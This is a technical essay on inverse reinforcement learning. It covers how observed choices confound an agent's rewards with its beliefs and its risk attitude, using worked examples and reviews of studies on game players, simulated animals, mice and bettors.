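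Many intermediate cases also fit. Suppose the money weight is 1, the danger weight is *w*, and the courier believes that the highway raises the chance of being on time by *d* compared with the lane. The highway pays 3 more and adds 1 unit of danger. It also adds a future gain of ½ × *d* × 4, because a delivery that starts on time pays 4 more. The highway's total advantage is therefore 3 + *w* + 2*d*, which must equal 2 to match the observed odds, so any pair with *w* = −1 − 2*d* fits. For example, if the courier believes both roads give the same chance of being on time, then *d* = 0 and *w* = −1.

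### How many unknowns there are

With three states and two actions, the reward has six numbers. The agent also has a belief about the next state after each of the six state-action pairs. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so two are free, which gives 12 more numbers. The discount factor brings the total to 19. The policy has one number per state, so the observer has to determine 19 numbers from three.

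| What the observer already knows | Unknown numbers | Numbers in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 3 |
| The discount factor and the reward | 12 | 3 |
| The discount factor and the beliefs | 6 | 3 |

Rawat and Rust's general formula gives 22 unknowns here. It counts all 18 transition probabilities, although six of them follow from the others, and only three of the rewards. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, the strict count is $n^2k + 1$ unknowns, while the policy provides $n(k-1)$ numbers. The gap widens quickly as states are added. With 100 states and two actions, the observer has 100 numbers from which to infer 20,001 unknowns.

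Most of the unknowns are beliefs, because their number grows with the square of the number of states, while the number of rewards grows only in proportion to the number of states. Assuming correct beliefs removes this largest group of unknowns, which may be part of the assumption's appeal.

### Assumptions that restore some information

Most methods assume that the agent's beliefs are correct. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) classifies earlier work by what each method allows the agent to get wrong. Of the 55 works it lists as examples of methods that infer rewards, only nine fall in classes that allow the agent's beliefs about the environment to be wrong.

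Newer methods for large data sets often make the assumption less visibly. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction and decide after each chapter whether to continue. A reader's expectations about the next chapter are hard to specify, so the method uses the chapters that actually followed. This seems reasonable for experienced readers of a consistent series, but it assumes that readers are right on average about what comes next.

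The observer could instead assume the reward is known and use behaviour to learn about beliefs. Professional tennis is a good candidate, because a server presumably wants to win the game. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied how servers choose between aiming at the receiver's left, right or body. They tested and rejected the hypothesis that every serving strategy gives the same chance of winning the game, as it would if servers and receivers were in equilibrium. For most elite servers, the best strategy the study could calculate would win significantly more often than their actual strategy.

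Rawat and Rust explain how such data can reveal what servers believe about their chances. The reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the remaining unknowns are the believed effects of each serve at each score. Knowing the reward isn't enough to identify these beliefs, as the count of 12 against 3 suggests, so they also restrict beliefs to a formula with few parameters. Without such a restriction, different beliefs can lead to the same choices. In the courier example, someone who thinks the chances of being on time are 0.6 and 0.1 chooses the same way as someone who thinks they are 0.75 and 0.25, because only the difference matters. The reward must also be correct. If a server avoids some serves to spare a sore shoulder, anyone using this method will mistake the effect of the soreness for a false belief about winning.

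A third possibility is to limit the reward to a few features with fixed weights. Suppose the police start clearing blocks ten minutes faster, and the traveller knows it. The short cut now counts as 20 + *b*(50 + *k*) minutes. For the traveller who puts the chance of a block at one in five and doesn't mind hold-ups as such, that is 30 minutes, the same as the main road, so they take each road half the time. For the traveller who knows the odds and has a hold-up weight of 60, it is 31 minutes, so they take the main road 67 per cent of the time.

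This works because *k* is the same before and after the change. If a shorter hold-up could also be less unpleasant per minute, the new observation would add a new unknown. A short list of features does not guarantee success either. The courier has only two weights, and fixing one still leaves the line *w* = −1 − 2*d*.

In the strictest version, the reward depends on the state alone. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition on the transition probabilities under which such a reward is unique up to a constant, provided those probabilities are known. If the courier's beliefs are unknown, the choices again determine only a product. Suppose the courier cares only about being on time, which is worth *x*. The highway's lead is then ½ × *d* × *x*, so *dx* must equal 4 to fit the data. The true *d* of ½ gives an *x* of 8, but *d* = −½ and *x* = −8 fit equally well.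 Those values describe a courier who wants to be late and wrongly believes that the highway makes this more likely.

### Learning beliefs on familiar tasks

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine infer a person's beliefs before their preferences. They use tasks with known rewards to find the one set of believed transition probabilities that makes the person's actions most likely across all the tasks. They then use those beliefs to infer the reward of a new task with standard inverse reinforcement learning. The method assumes that people follow the soft-max rule given their beliefs, and that those beliefs don't change between tasks.

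A single known task is usually not enough to identify a person's beliefs, because the best-fitting beliefs may be that whatever the person does leads straight to the goal. It is harder to explain behaviour this way across several tasks with different goals. In the example with three states and two actions, estimating the 12 unknown probabilities takes at least four tasks, even in the best case, because each task supplies only three numbers. Reddy and his co-authors also tried restricting the beliefs so that the simulated person could mistake one action's effect for another's but couldn't expect an outcome that no action would produce. In simulations, the estimated beliefs became more accurate with more tasks, and the restriction helped when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

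They then tested whether the estimated beliefs helped to infer rewards, using simulated people who moved around a grid with mistaken beliefs about what their actions did. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed correct beliefs, failed to learn the reward. Using the estimated beliefs made it possible to infer rewards accurately. An algorithm that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method. They note that their method could in principle run without known rewards, but in practice this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to find.

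Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. The model represented a player's beliefs as values for seven physical settings, including engine power and game speed. Players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and their play best fitted a belief that the game ran slower than it did.

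The computer then used those beliefs to help the players. For each key press, it inferred what result the player expected and chose the action that would come closest to producing it in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Nobody knows what the players believed, so the evidence for the inferred beliefs is that the help worked. That evidence is decent but not conclusive, because the help also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. The paper also mentions that people may know how things move but use a simplified version because they can't plan with all the detail. Slow reactions might produce much the same behaviour.

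### Mistaken foragers

Neuroscientists often want to infer both an animal's beliefs and its preferences, and they can't tell the animal what the reward is. Inverse rational control estimates both together. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tested the method on a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food comes and goes at random, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. Food adds 1 to the animal's reward, pressing the button to open a box subtracts 0.3, and each step between locations subtracts 0.2. The animal can also rest in the middle for a small reward.

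Wu and her co-authors gave the animal mistaken beliefs. For example, it believed that food appeared in the first box with probability 0.2 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.1, when the true figures were 0.15 and 0.05. From 5,000 time steps of colours, movements and button presses, they estimated the rates the animal assumed and its costs. They alternated between inferring what the animal probably believed at each moment and adjusting the estimates to make its actions more likely.

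The estimates came out close to the true settings, but they overstated how often the simulated animal expected food to appear, how long it expected food to stay, and the penalty it attached to pressing the button. These errors offset each other, because more expected food and a larger penalty together imply about the same number of presses. This is the trade-off between probability and stake, seen in a fitted model. A second simulated animal with the estimated settings behaved very much like the first, which confirms that the model fits but also means that comparing behaviour would not have exposed the errors. Wu and colleagues could see the errors only because they had chosen the true values themselves. They expect the errors to shrink with more data.

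The estimation is possible because the observer already knows so much. The animal must act sensibly on its beliefs, apart from a little noise, and understand how the task works, so that it can be wrong only about a handful of numbers. Fixing the value of food at 1 provides a unit for the costs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to continuous movement, using a simulated version of a task in which animals steer towards "fireflies". The method first trains a neural network to act well under every combination of beliefs and rewards in the family, then searches for the combination that best explains the observed path. It also allows for noise in the animal's senses that the experimenter can't see. It recovered the settings of simulated agents, but still relies on a rational agent and a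 known family of tasks.

### A prior on how well informed the expert is

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also estimate reward and beliefs together, but let the beliefs take a much wider range of forms. To choose among the combinations, they add a prior that favours accurate beliefs. For each observed step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, an explanation scores

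$$\log \pi(a|s) + \lambda \log \hat p(s'|s,a)$$

where $\hat p$ stands for the expert's beliefs. The first term is higher when the explanation makes the expert's actions likely, and the second is higher when the beliefs predict what happened next. The number λ expresses how well informed the observer thinks the expert is. A very large λ amounts to assuming correct beliefs, and a λ near zero lets the beliefs be whatever best suits the actions.

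The proof shows that any beliefs fit some reward, so if the reward could take any form, every set of beliefs could explain the actions equally well. The second term alone would then determine which beliefs the method selects, and even a tiny λ would select the true probabilities. The size of λ matters only when the reward is restricted, and the selected beliefs then depend on both the prior and the restriction.

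Wei and colleagues tested different values of λ on a five-by-five grid where the reward depended only on the square, using 100 demonstrations of an expert walking from one corner to the opposite one. On their scale, the goal square should score 1 and all the others 0. With λ at 0.001, the goal scored only 0.21, and the estimated beliefs included many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. The goal's score rose to 0.43 with λ at 0.5 and was 0.41 with λ at 10. The conventional method, which estimates the transition probabilities first and then holds them fixed, gave 0.36.

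The impossible moves are what we would expect if the observer can't separate a very attractive goal from an overly optimistic view of how easy it is to reach. Wei and colleagues say the prior reduces this problem "to some extent". But the test favours the prior, because nothing in the set-up gave the expert mistaken beliefs. If the expert were wrong about the grid, a large λ would push the estimated beliefs towards the truth, and the expert's mistakes would be attributed to the reward. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of priors for biased human demonstrators to future work.

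They also ran two versions of the method on simulated robots, with ten expert demonstrations for each. These versions did better than the earlier algorithms in six of nine settings. The comparison measured how well the resulting robots moved, so it supports the method as a way to train robots but has little bearing on whether the estimated beliefs were the expert's own.

### Comparing recorded sequences

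People choose actions partly based on what they expect to follow, so observed actions confound their beliefs with their preferences. An observer could instead show someone two recordings and ask which they prefer. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) analyses such choices, with each recording a finite sequence of states and actions. The recording shows what followed each action, so the person doesn't have to predict it. Their beliefs affect the choice only through what they expect to happen after the recording ends.

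Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a recording by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the sum of the rewards it contains plus the value the person attaches to its final state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The observer estimates $r$ and $V$ from many comparisons, and $V$ need not be accurate. If both recordings end in the same state, $V$ cancels and the comparison depends only on the rewards.

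This separates the two couriers whose road choices were identical. Each courier compares two recordings, one of each road, that both start and end on time. For the courier who knows the roads and has a danger weight of −2, the highway recording is better by 5 − 4 = 1. With the same noise as before, this courier prefers it 67 per cent of the time. For the courier whose beliefs about the roads are reversed and who cares only about money, it is better by 7 − 4 = 3, and this courier prefers it 89 per cent of the time. Their beliefs about the punctuality of the roads no longer matter, because both recordings end on time.

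Two earlier models of such comparisons handle beliefs less well. The first counts only the rewards in the recording, as if people ignored how things were likely to continue. A chess player whose sole aim is to win will usually prefer a sequence that captures the opponent's queen, and an observer using this model would conclude that the player values capturing queens. The second model, cumulative advantage, adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available. It takes the future into account, but the observer has to assume that the person predicts the future correctly in order to recover the reward from it.

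Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. They therefore prefer recordings in which the robot goes left. An observer who uses cumulative advantage and knows the real grid will infer that the person finds something on the left rewarding. An observer who uses the bootstrapped return will attribute the preference to $V$ instead.

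They prove that this works in general under two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes the person's preferences between lotteries over infinitely long futures. The second is that the person compares recordings by imagining how each would continue, using the same imagined policy and transition probabilities for both. If both axioms hold, some pair of $r$ and $V$ fits the comparisons, and the $r$ in any such pair gives the person's true preferences over those lotteries.

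The imagined continuation can be quite wrong, but where a recording ends must have no permanent effect on how often each state occurs in that continuation. This excludes, for instance, a person who thinks that one ending leads to lasting ruin and another to lasting success.

In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, and one of them believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step recordings to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Marklund and Van Roy made the task harder by excluding pairs with the same final state. Learning was faster when all recordings ended in the same place, and slower when $V$ was large compared with the rewards, because differences in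 the imagined future then outweighed the differences the observer was trying to measure.

These assumptions are weaker than assuming that people's beliefs are correct, but they still include a behavioural model. The method also works if people ignore the future, because $V$ can be zero everywhere. But if people judge recordings by cumulative advantage, the method recovers their preferences only when their beliefs are correct.

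It also recovers much less about beliefs than about rewards. $V$ gives a single number for each state, which combines the person's beliefs, their rewards and the policy they imagine. A high value for a corner of the grid might mean that the person thinks the robot can pass through walls, or that it will take a faster route. An observer who knows the reward can at least rule out a third explanation, that the person values the corner for its own sake.

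## Trade-off weights or a curved utility

Even if the agent knows the true odds and the observer knows this, caution can come from either the trade-off weights or the utility curve. We described the traveller who squares the minutes as caring about time and disliking risk. We could equally put the square in the reward and describe a risk-neutral person for whom an 80-minute journey is 16 times as bad as a 20-minute one. Both descriptions imply the same choices for any single journey, whatever the odds.

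This happens because a one-step choice depends only on the average of $U(r(x))$, where $r(x)$ is the reward of outcome $x$ and $U$ is the utility curve. If we replace the reward with $V(r)$, for any strictly increasing function $V$, and replace the utility curve with one that first undoes $V$ and then applies $U$, the composite stays the same and so does every choice. An observer who could offer every possible lottery would recover the composite, apart from its zero and its unit, but couldn't tell how much of its curvature comes from the reward. The earlier lottery over clear journeys identified the curvature traveller only because we assumed that a risk-neutral traveller counts every minute equally.

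Two decisions in a row provide more information, because rewards add up over decisions and the utility curve applies to the sum.

### A curve applied to the total

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli model an agent that makes $H$ decisions and chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H)\,\big]$$

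Each reward lies between 0 and 1, later rewards are not discounted, and $U$ can be any continuous, strictly increasing curve. Setting $U(0) = 0$ and $U(H) = H$ fixes the units. Unlike the soft-max courier, this agent never makes mistakes.

Partway through an episode, an agent that has accumulated reward $y$ compares options by the average of $U$ applied to $y$ plus future reward. If $U$ is linear, $y$ adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the choice. If $U$ is curved, $y$ determines which part of the curve the options fall on, so the agent may act differently on two visits to the same state even though its preferences haven't changed.

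Ignoring $y$ can be costly for such an agent. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble with about a 65 per cent chance of 1. With the utilities they list, always making the same choice gives an average utility of 2.6, whichever choice it is, on a scale from 0 to 4. Gambling only when the agent already has 1 gives 3.0. (The paper puts the difference at 0.5, but its numbers give 0.4.)

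If every action's outcome is certain, each plan leads to one known total. Any rising curve ranks those totals in the same order as a straight line does, so the optimal policies are the same, as Lazzati and Metelli prove. An observer who sees only certain outcomes can learn something about the weights but nothing about the curve.

That result holds only if the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose a soft-max agent with square-root utility and the courier's level of noise chooses between a sure 60 and a sure 50. It picks the 60 with odds of about 1.6 to 1 if it has nothing, but only 1.1 to 1 if it already has 1,000, because the extra 10 then adds less utility. An observer could infer the curve from this pattern of mistakes, but people would produce much the same pattern if they paid less attention when they were rich.

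Chance outcomes reveal more, but often not much. Lazzati and Metelli's simplest example has two actions, which lead to these totals:

| Total | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% |

The averages are 1.35 and 1.4, so a risk-neutral agent takes action 2. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Since $U(2) = 2$, the choice implies that

$$U(1.5) \le \tfrac{2}{3}\,\big(1 + U(1)\big)$$

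This condition leaves a third of the possible pairs of values for $U(1)$ and $U(1.5)$, measured by area. Two agents can both take action 1 and still disagree about other choices. An agent with values of 0.4 and 0.9 would rather have an even chance of 0 or 2 than a sure 1, while an agent with values of 1.5 and 1.6 would rather have the sure 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that optimal behaviour in every possible environment would determine the curve, but only if the observer already knows the reward.

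### Paying the utility in instalments

When the reward is unknown, a risk-neutral agent can imitate any utility curve exactly, provided its reward may depend on what it has already accumulated. Give it the following reward for receiving $r$ when it already has $y$:

$$\rho(y, r) = U(y + r) - U(y)$$

Write $y_t$ for the total before decision $t$, so that $y_1 = 0$ and $y_{t+1} = y_t + r_t$. Adding up the new rewards gives

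$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big[\,U(y_{t+1}) - U(y_t)\,\big] = U(y_{H+1}) - U(0)$$

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is the utility of the whole return, less a constant. If we start adding at a later decision, we get the final utility less $U(y)$, which the agent can no longer change. So at every point, the risk-neutral agent ranks its options exactly as the original agent does.

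The proof compares the two agents along each sequence of events separately, so it holds for any transition probabilities and any beliefs. Observing the agents in new environments therefore can't separate them either. Giving the utility in instalments is potential shaping again, with $U(y)$ as the potential, applied to an agent that would otherwise receive all its utility at the end, so the soft-max policy stays the same too. If later rewards are discounted, $y$ has to be the discounted total, and the instalments need no further discounting.

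For small rewards, the instalment is roughly $r$ times the slope of the curve at $y$. If $r$ is a weighted sum of features, the slope multiplies every weight and leaves their ratios unchanged. With square-root utility, the slope is 0.05 when $y$ is 100 and 0.005 when $y$ is 10,000. A courier with weights of 1 for money and −2 for danger would therefore look like a risk-neutral courier whose weights are 0.05 and −0.1 at first, and 0.005 and −0.01 later on.

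Not every reward that depends on $y$ comes from a utility curve. Suppose an agent values a payment $r$ at $r/(1+y)$. Two payments of 1 are worth 1 + ½ = 1.5, while a single payment of 2 is worth 2, so this agent prefers the single payment even when everything is certain. An agent with a utility curve over the total would be indifferent, since both plans add up to 2. Choices without risk can therefore rule out every utility curve over the total, although they can't determine a curve's shape.

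*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a method for learning rewards that depend on history. The method uses behaviour to infer a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the relevant past and sets the reward accordingly. Applied to an agent with a curved utility, a method like this could explain the agent's choices reasonably well by tracking a few ranges of accumulated reward, with no reference to risk.

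### The same choice with 0 and with 1,000 in hand

The equivalence requires the weights to change with $y$. Constant weights are easier to rule out, and Lazzati and Metelli suggest how with an intuitive example. A person reaches the same state with either nothing or 1,000 euros, and then chooses between a safe 50 and a gamble that pays 150 or nothing. They expect most people to play safe in the first case and gamble in the second. If the gamble is an even chance and the person has square-root utility, the numbers are:

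| Already in hand | Utility of a sure 50 | Average utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √50 = 7.07 | ½√150 + ½√0 = 6.12 | Sure 50 |
| 1,000 | √1,050 = 32.40 | ½√1,150 + ½√1,000 = 32.77 | Gamble |

A risk-neutral person with constant weights can't behave like this, because only $y$ has changed and such a person ignores it. Multiplying the value of money by a positive factor that depends on $y$ doesn't explain the caution either, because the gamble pays 75 on average and any positive multiple of 75 is more than the same multiple of 50. The person is cautious because the curve flattens over the range of a single payment, so that, starting from nothing, 150 is worth only 1.7 times as much as 50.

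We could instead treat spread as another feature with a constant weight, and value each option at its average minus $c$ standard deviations. The gamble has an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 75, so it beats the sure 50 when $75 - 75c > 50$, which means $c$ is below one third. Adding 1,000 to both options does not change this cut-off. If a person refuses the gamble with nothing in hand but accepts it with 1,000, no fixed penalty fits both choices unless $c$ is exactly one third and the options tie.

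If the choice doesn't change, however, the person may still be averse to risk. Take the exponential utility $U(G) = -e^{-aG}$, where $a$ is positive. Then

$$U(y + x) = e^{-ay}\,U(x)$$

so having $y$ in hand multiplies the utility of every option by the same positive number, and their order never changes. With $a = 0.02$, the sure 50 scores −0.37 and the gamble −0.52, and the person refuses the gamble at any level of wealth. Only straight and exponential curves have this property. In a single environment, an exponential agent's choices depend only on the state and the number of decisions left, so a reward that ignores $y$ can reproduce them. Choices at repeated visits to a state therefore can't separate this kind of risk aversion from trade-off weights.

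### What else could change the choice

Mistaken or uncertain beliefs can produce the same change without a curved utility. Suppose a risk-neutral person doesn't trust the stated odds and starts by treating every chance of winning between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After losing the gamble twice, they put the chance at one in four, so the gamble is worth 37.5 to them and they take the sure 50. After winning twice, they put it at three in four, so the gamble is worth 112.5 and they take it. When accumulated reward comes from past wins and losses, it changes together with beliefs. An experimenter can largely separate the two by assigning starting sums at random, so that the sums give no information about the odds.

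The observer also has to know where the person starts counting. The square-root person switches to the gamble at just 6.25 in hand. Anyone with modest savings who included them in $y$ would gamble both times, so a person whose choice changes must be leaving most of their wealth out. The starting point also matters for the traveller who squares the minutes. If they square each trip separately, the main road is better. If they square the day's total and the trip home offers the same two roads, the short cut is better, because taking it both ways has an expected penalty of 3,352, against 60² = 3,600 for the main road. The same curve can therefore make the traveller cautious or bold, depending on whether they count by the trip or by the day.

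Computing $y$ also requires knowing the rewards it sums, and the reward is usually what the observer wants to find out. Lazzati and Metelli point out that an observer who doesn't know the reward would have to record the whole history of states and actions, and the number of possible histories quickly becomes very large. The test is therefore practical mainly when something visible, such as money, can stand in for the reward.

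Leaving $y$ out altogether distorts the result. If the square-root person arrives with nothing half the time and with 1,000 the other half, they gamble on half their visits, and a soft-max model without $y$ fits this pattern as indifference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns more generally that when a model omits a relevant state, the learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints as well as preferences.

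### Fifteen people on a ladder

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members how they would play a game with four levels, called Low, Medium, High and Top. Players start at Medium and have five moves. On each move, they can collect their level's pay (0, 30, 100 or 500 euros) and stay where they are, or collect double at a one-in-five risk of dropping a level. They can also collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of climbing a level. The participants knew all the odds and said what they would do in 33 situations, which differed in the level, the move and the money collected so far. For ten of the 15, the money collected so far affected at least some answers.

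This is reasonable evidence that accumulated reward affects people's choices, since the participants had nothing to learn about the odds. But nobody played for real money, and the participants belonged to a research group that could follow a technical description of the game. The questions may also have encouraged the result. Nine of them concerned the fourth move at Medium and differed only in the money accumulated so far, which could lead participants to think that money should matter. A single careless answer among the nine would also have counted as a change.

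The answers are weaker evidence of which utility curve people have. Lazzati and Metelli measured how far each participant's policy fell short of the best possible policy under several curves. The average shortfall was 28 per cent with a straight line (risk-neutrality), 13 per cent with a square root and 45 per cent with a square. They conclude that the square root represents the participants better than risk-neutrality does.

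That comparison favours the square root for a reason unrelated to behaviour. Earning 64 when 100 was possible is a shortfall of 36 per cent in money but only 20 per cent in square roots, because taking square roots compresses the difference. Working backwards through the game shows that the best plan is the same under both curves. The player climbs whenever possible and collects double at the Top, on the last move, and at Medium with two moves left. Under either curve, the player would ignore the money earned so far, so square-root utility can't explain why ten participants took it into account.

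Participants also answered standard gamble questions, which measure a utility curve directly. Each question asks what chance of winning 5,000 euros, rather than nothing, would be as good as a guaranteed smaller sum. The curves fitted to their answers left an average shortfall of 22 per cent. One participant's own curve left only 2 per cent, compared with 56 for a straight line, but another's left 76. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their attitude to single gambles in a five-move game, and that the square root probably suits this game too well. For two participants, every curve fitted to within about 1 per cent, so their behaviour provided almost no information about risk attitude.

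### Reserves, thirst and weights that change over time

Square-root utility makes people bolder as they get richer, but with other utilities, larger reserves can make an animal more cautious. For example, a small bird might need 10 units of food by nightfall to survive. It can visit a patch that reliably yields 5, or one that yields 0 or 10 with equal probability. The risky patch gives it an even chance of survival whether it already has 3 units or 6, but the reliable patch guarantees starvation with 3 and survival with 6. Under what biologists call the energy-budget rule, a forager should take risks when it expects to fall short and avoid them otherwise. The bird's best choice changes with its reserves because its utility is a step at 10 units, while its weight on food stays the same.

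Behavioural economists describe people becoming more willing to gamble both after a win (the house-money effect) and when a gamble could recover a loss (the break-even effect). A single utility curve can produce both effects only if it bends one way around the break-even point and the other way elsewhere. The more bends the observer allows, the less any single change in behaviour counts as evidence for a curved utility.

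An agent close to ruin may be cautious without having a curved utility. Suppose a risk-neutral trader can take an even bet that wins 70 or loses 50, for an average gain of 10. If the trader has only 50, and losing it would close a business expected to earn another 100, the bet loses 40 on average. Reserves matter here because they affect what the trader can do next. A test for a curved utility needs reserves that count towards the total without changing later opportunities, which is hard to arrange for energy or working capital.

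Neuroscientists have mostly modelled such changes as changes in the weights. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, start from the observation that an animal's goals vary with thirst, satiation, fatigue and curiosity. Their method builds the reward from a few goal maps, each of which assigns a value to every place:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

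Here $u_k(s)$ is the value of place $s$ on map $k$, and the weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ drifts slowly over time. At each moment, the animal follows the soft-max rule and is risk-neutral. In a simulation with 200 paths through a small grid, the true weight on water fell while the weight on home rose, and the method recovered both accurately. The method was then applied to mice that had moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. For ten thirsty mice, it found one map centred on the water port and another on the way home.

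Suppose a real mouse's weights moved in opposite directions, as they did in the simulation. A utility curve over a single total couldn't explain this, because for small rewards it scales all the weights by the same factor. Separate curves for water and for safety at home could explain it. The instalment argument applies to each good separately, so "thirst fades as the mouse drinks" and "the mouse has a concave utility for water" can be two descriptions of the same behaviour.

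The model differs from a utility curve in two other ways. Its weights depend only on the time since the start of a path, so at any given time a mouse that has just drunk and one that hasn't have the same reward function. It also assumes that the mouse plans as if its present weights will last forever, whereas an agent with a utility curve foresees how each reward will change the value of the next. This second difference could in principle be used to tell the two apart, since only a mouse with foresight would change its route now because it expects to be less thirsty later.

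In the labyrinth, a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*). A mouse that walked away after drinking might have been less thirsty, or might have learned that the port would stay dry for a while. An observer whose model leaves out the 90-second limit would infer a falling weight on water in either case.

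Later methods replace the drifting weights with switches between a few separate goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) lets the switches and rewards depend on recent history by adding past locations to the state. The computation grows quickly, because a memory of two locations turns 127 states into 16,129. Sheng and colleagues use a small neural network that builds its own summary of the past. On the same mice, their method predicted unseen behaviour better, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73 (closer to zero is better), and found three goals: water, home and exploration.

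Sheng and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated agent that becomes frustrated. Each time the agent runs into a barrier, a hidden counter goes up by one and the chance that it abandons its goal rises by 15 percentage points, up to 90 per cent. The network tracked the counter well, which shows that it can detect an influence of the past, but the people who wrote the simulation supplied the interpretation of that influence as frustration. An agent that still wanted to reach the goal but grew more convinced with each collision that the route was closed could give up in the same way.

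Flexible weights also make the basic ambiguity worse. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when rewards can vary over time, the ambiguity about which reward fits the behaviour arises at every step instead of just once. Its method favours rewards that switch rarely or combine a few shared features. Ashwood and colleagues likewise assume that thirst and fatigue change slowly. Both assumptions are plausible for a mouse's needs, but they could mislead when one large win changes a person's attitude to the next gamble.

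### Learning the reward and the risk attitude together

Lazzati and Metelli leave learning the reward and the curve together for future work. Their review describes the assumptions that earlier methods needed to attempt both. Majumdar and colleagues (2017) use a simplified environment in which the same chance events affect all actions, and a family of risk measures that ignores any sure amount already in hand. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020) use a formula from prospect theory with soft-max choices that depend only on the current state. Cao and colleagues (2024) apply the utility curve to the reward at each moment instead of to the total, which is similar to putting the square into the traveller's reward for each journey. All three methods rule out the change of choice between 0 and 1,000.

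*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) treats the reward as random and estimates its whole distribution, including spread and skew, for each action in each state. The method looks for rewards that make the expert at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return. This uses more of the data than matching averages does, but the method doesn't learn the attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues choose a risk measure before each run, usually the average of the worst 5 per cent of returns.

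With that measure, the gamble between 150 and nothing scores 0, so the agent takes the sure 50. If it has already accumulated 1,000, the gamble scores 1,000 and the sure option scores 1,050, so it takes the sure 50 again. The convergence proof assumes that adding a sure amount to the return always raises the score by exactly that amount, which rules out any effect of accumulated reward on the choice.

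In one test, a simulated risk-averse agent could walk to a reliable goal or to one whose reward varied widely, and it chose the reliable goal in nine out of ten demonstrations. The method found both goals and correctly inferred that the second goal's reward varied. But a risk-neutral agent that found the second goal less rewarding could make the same choices. The method infers a spread in reward because it assumes the agent is averse to spread, and the size of the inferred spread depends on how strong an aversion it assumes. For a normally distributed reward, the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes lies 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, and the average of the worst 25 per cent lies 1.27 below it. An observer who assumed that the agent judged goals by the worst 25 per cent, the milder aversion, would need a spread 1.6 times as large to explain the same avoidance.

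Wu and colleagues report that the choice of risk measure matters little as long as it isn't too far from the expert's real attitude to risk. An observer of real people or animals wouldn't know that attitude. Wu and colleagues don't claim to recover a unique reward, and they leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

They also inferred rewards from 159 sequences of movements such as sniffing and grooming, in recordings of mice exploring an arena, and compared them with dopamine levels recorded at the same time. Average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, and the distributions had broadly similar shapes. The correlation is modest, and dopamine is an imperfect proxy for reward, but a measurement that doesn't come from behaviour might favour one of two explanations that predict the same choices.

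## Risk attitude or distorted probabilities

If a horse at odds of 100/1 comes first, a one-dollar bet on it pays 100 dollars and returns the stake. Otherwise, the bettor loses the dollar. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, analysed 6.4 million horse starts in the United States between 1992 and 2001. Bettors lost about 61 per cent of what they staked at odds of 100/1 or longer, compared with 23 per cent for betting at random and 5.5 per cent for backing the favourite in every race. Economists have known about this pattern since 1949 and call it the favourite-longshot bias.

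Perhaps bettors know the odds but enjoy risk, so that a small chance of a large win is worth more to them than its average payout. Or perhaps they are risk-neutral and overestimate small chances. Snowberg and Wolfers turn each explanation into an equation by supposing that all bettors are alike and that the odds adjust until every bet is exactly as attractive as not betting. Write $p$ for a horse's true chance of winning and $O$ for its odds. For the risk-lover with correct beliefs,

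$$p\,U(O) = 1$$

where the utility curve $U$ gives 0 for losing the stake and 1 for not betting. For the risk-neutral bettor who treats a chance of $p$ as if it were $\pi(p)$,

$$\pi(p)\,(O+1) = 1$$

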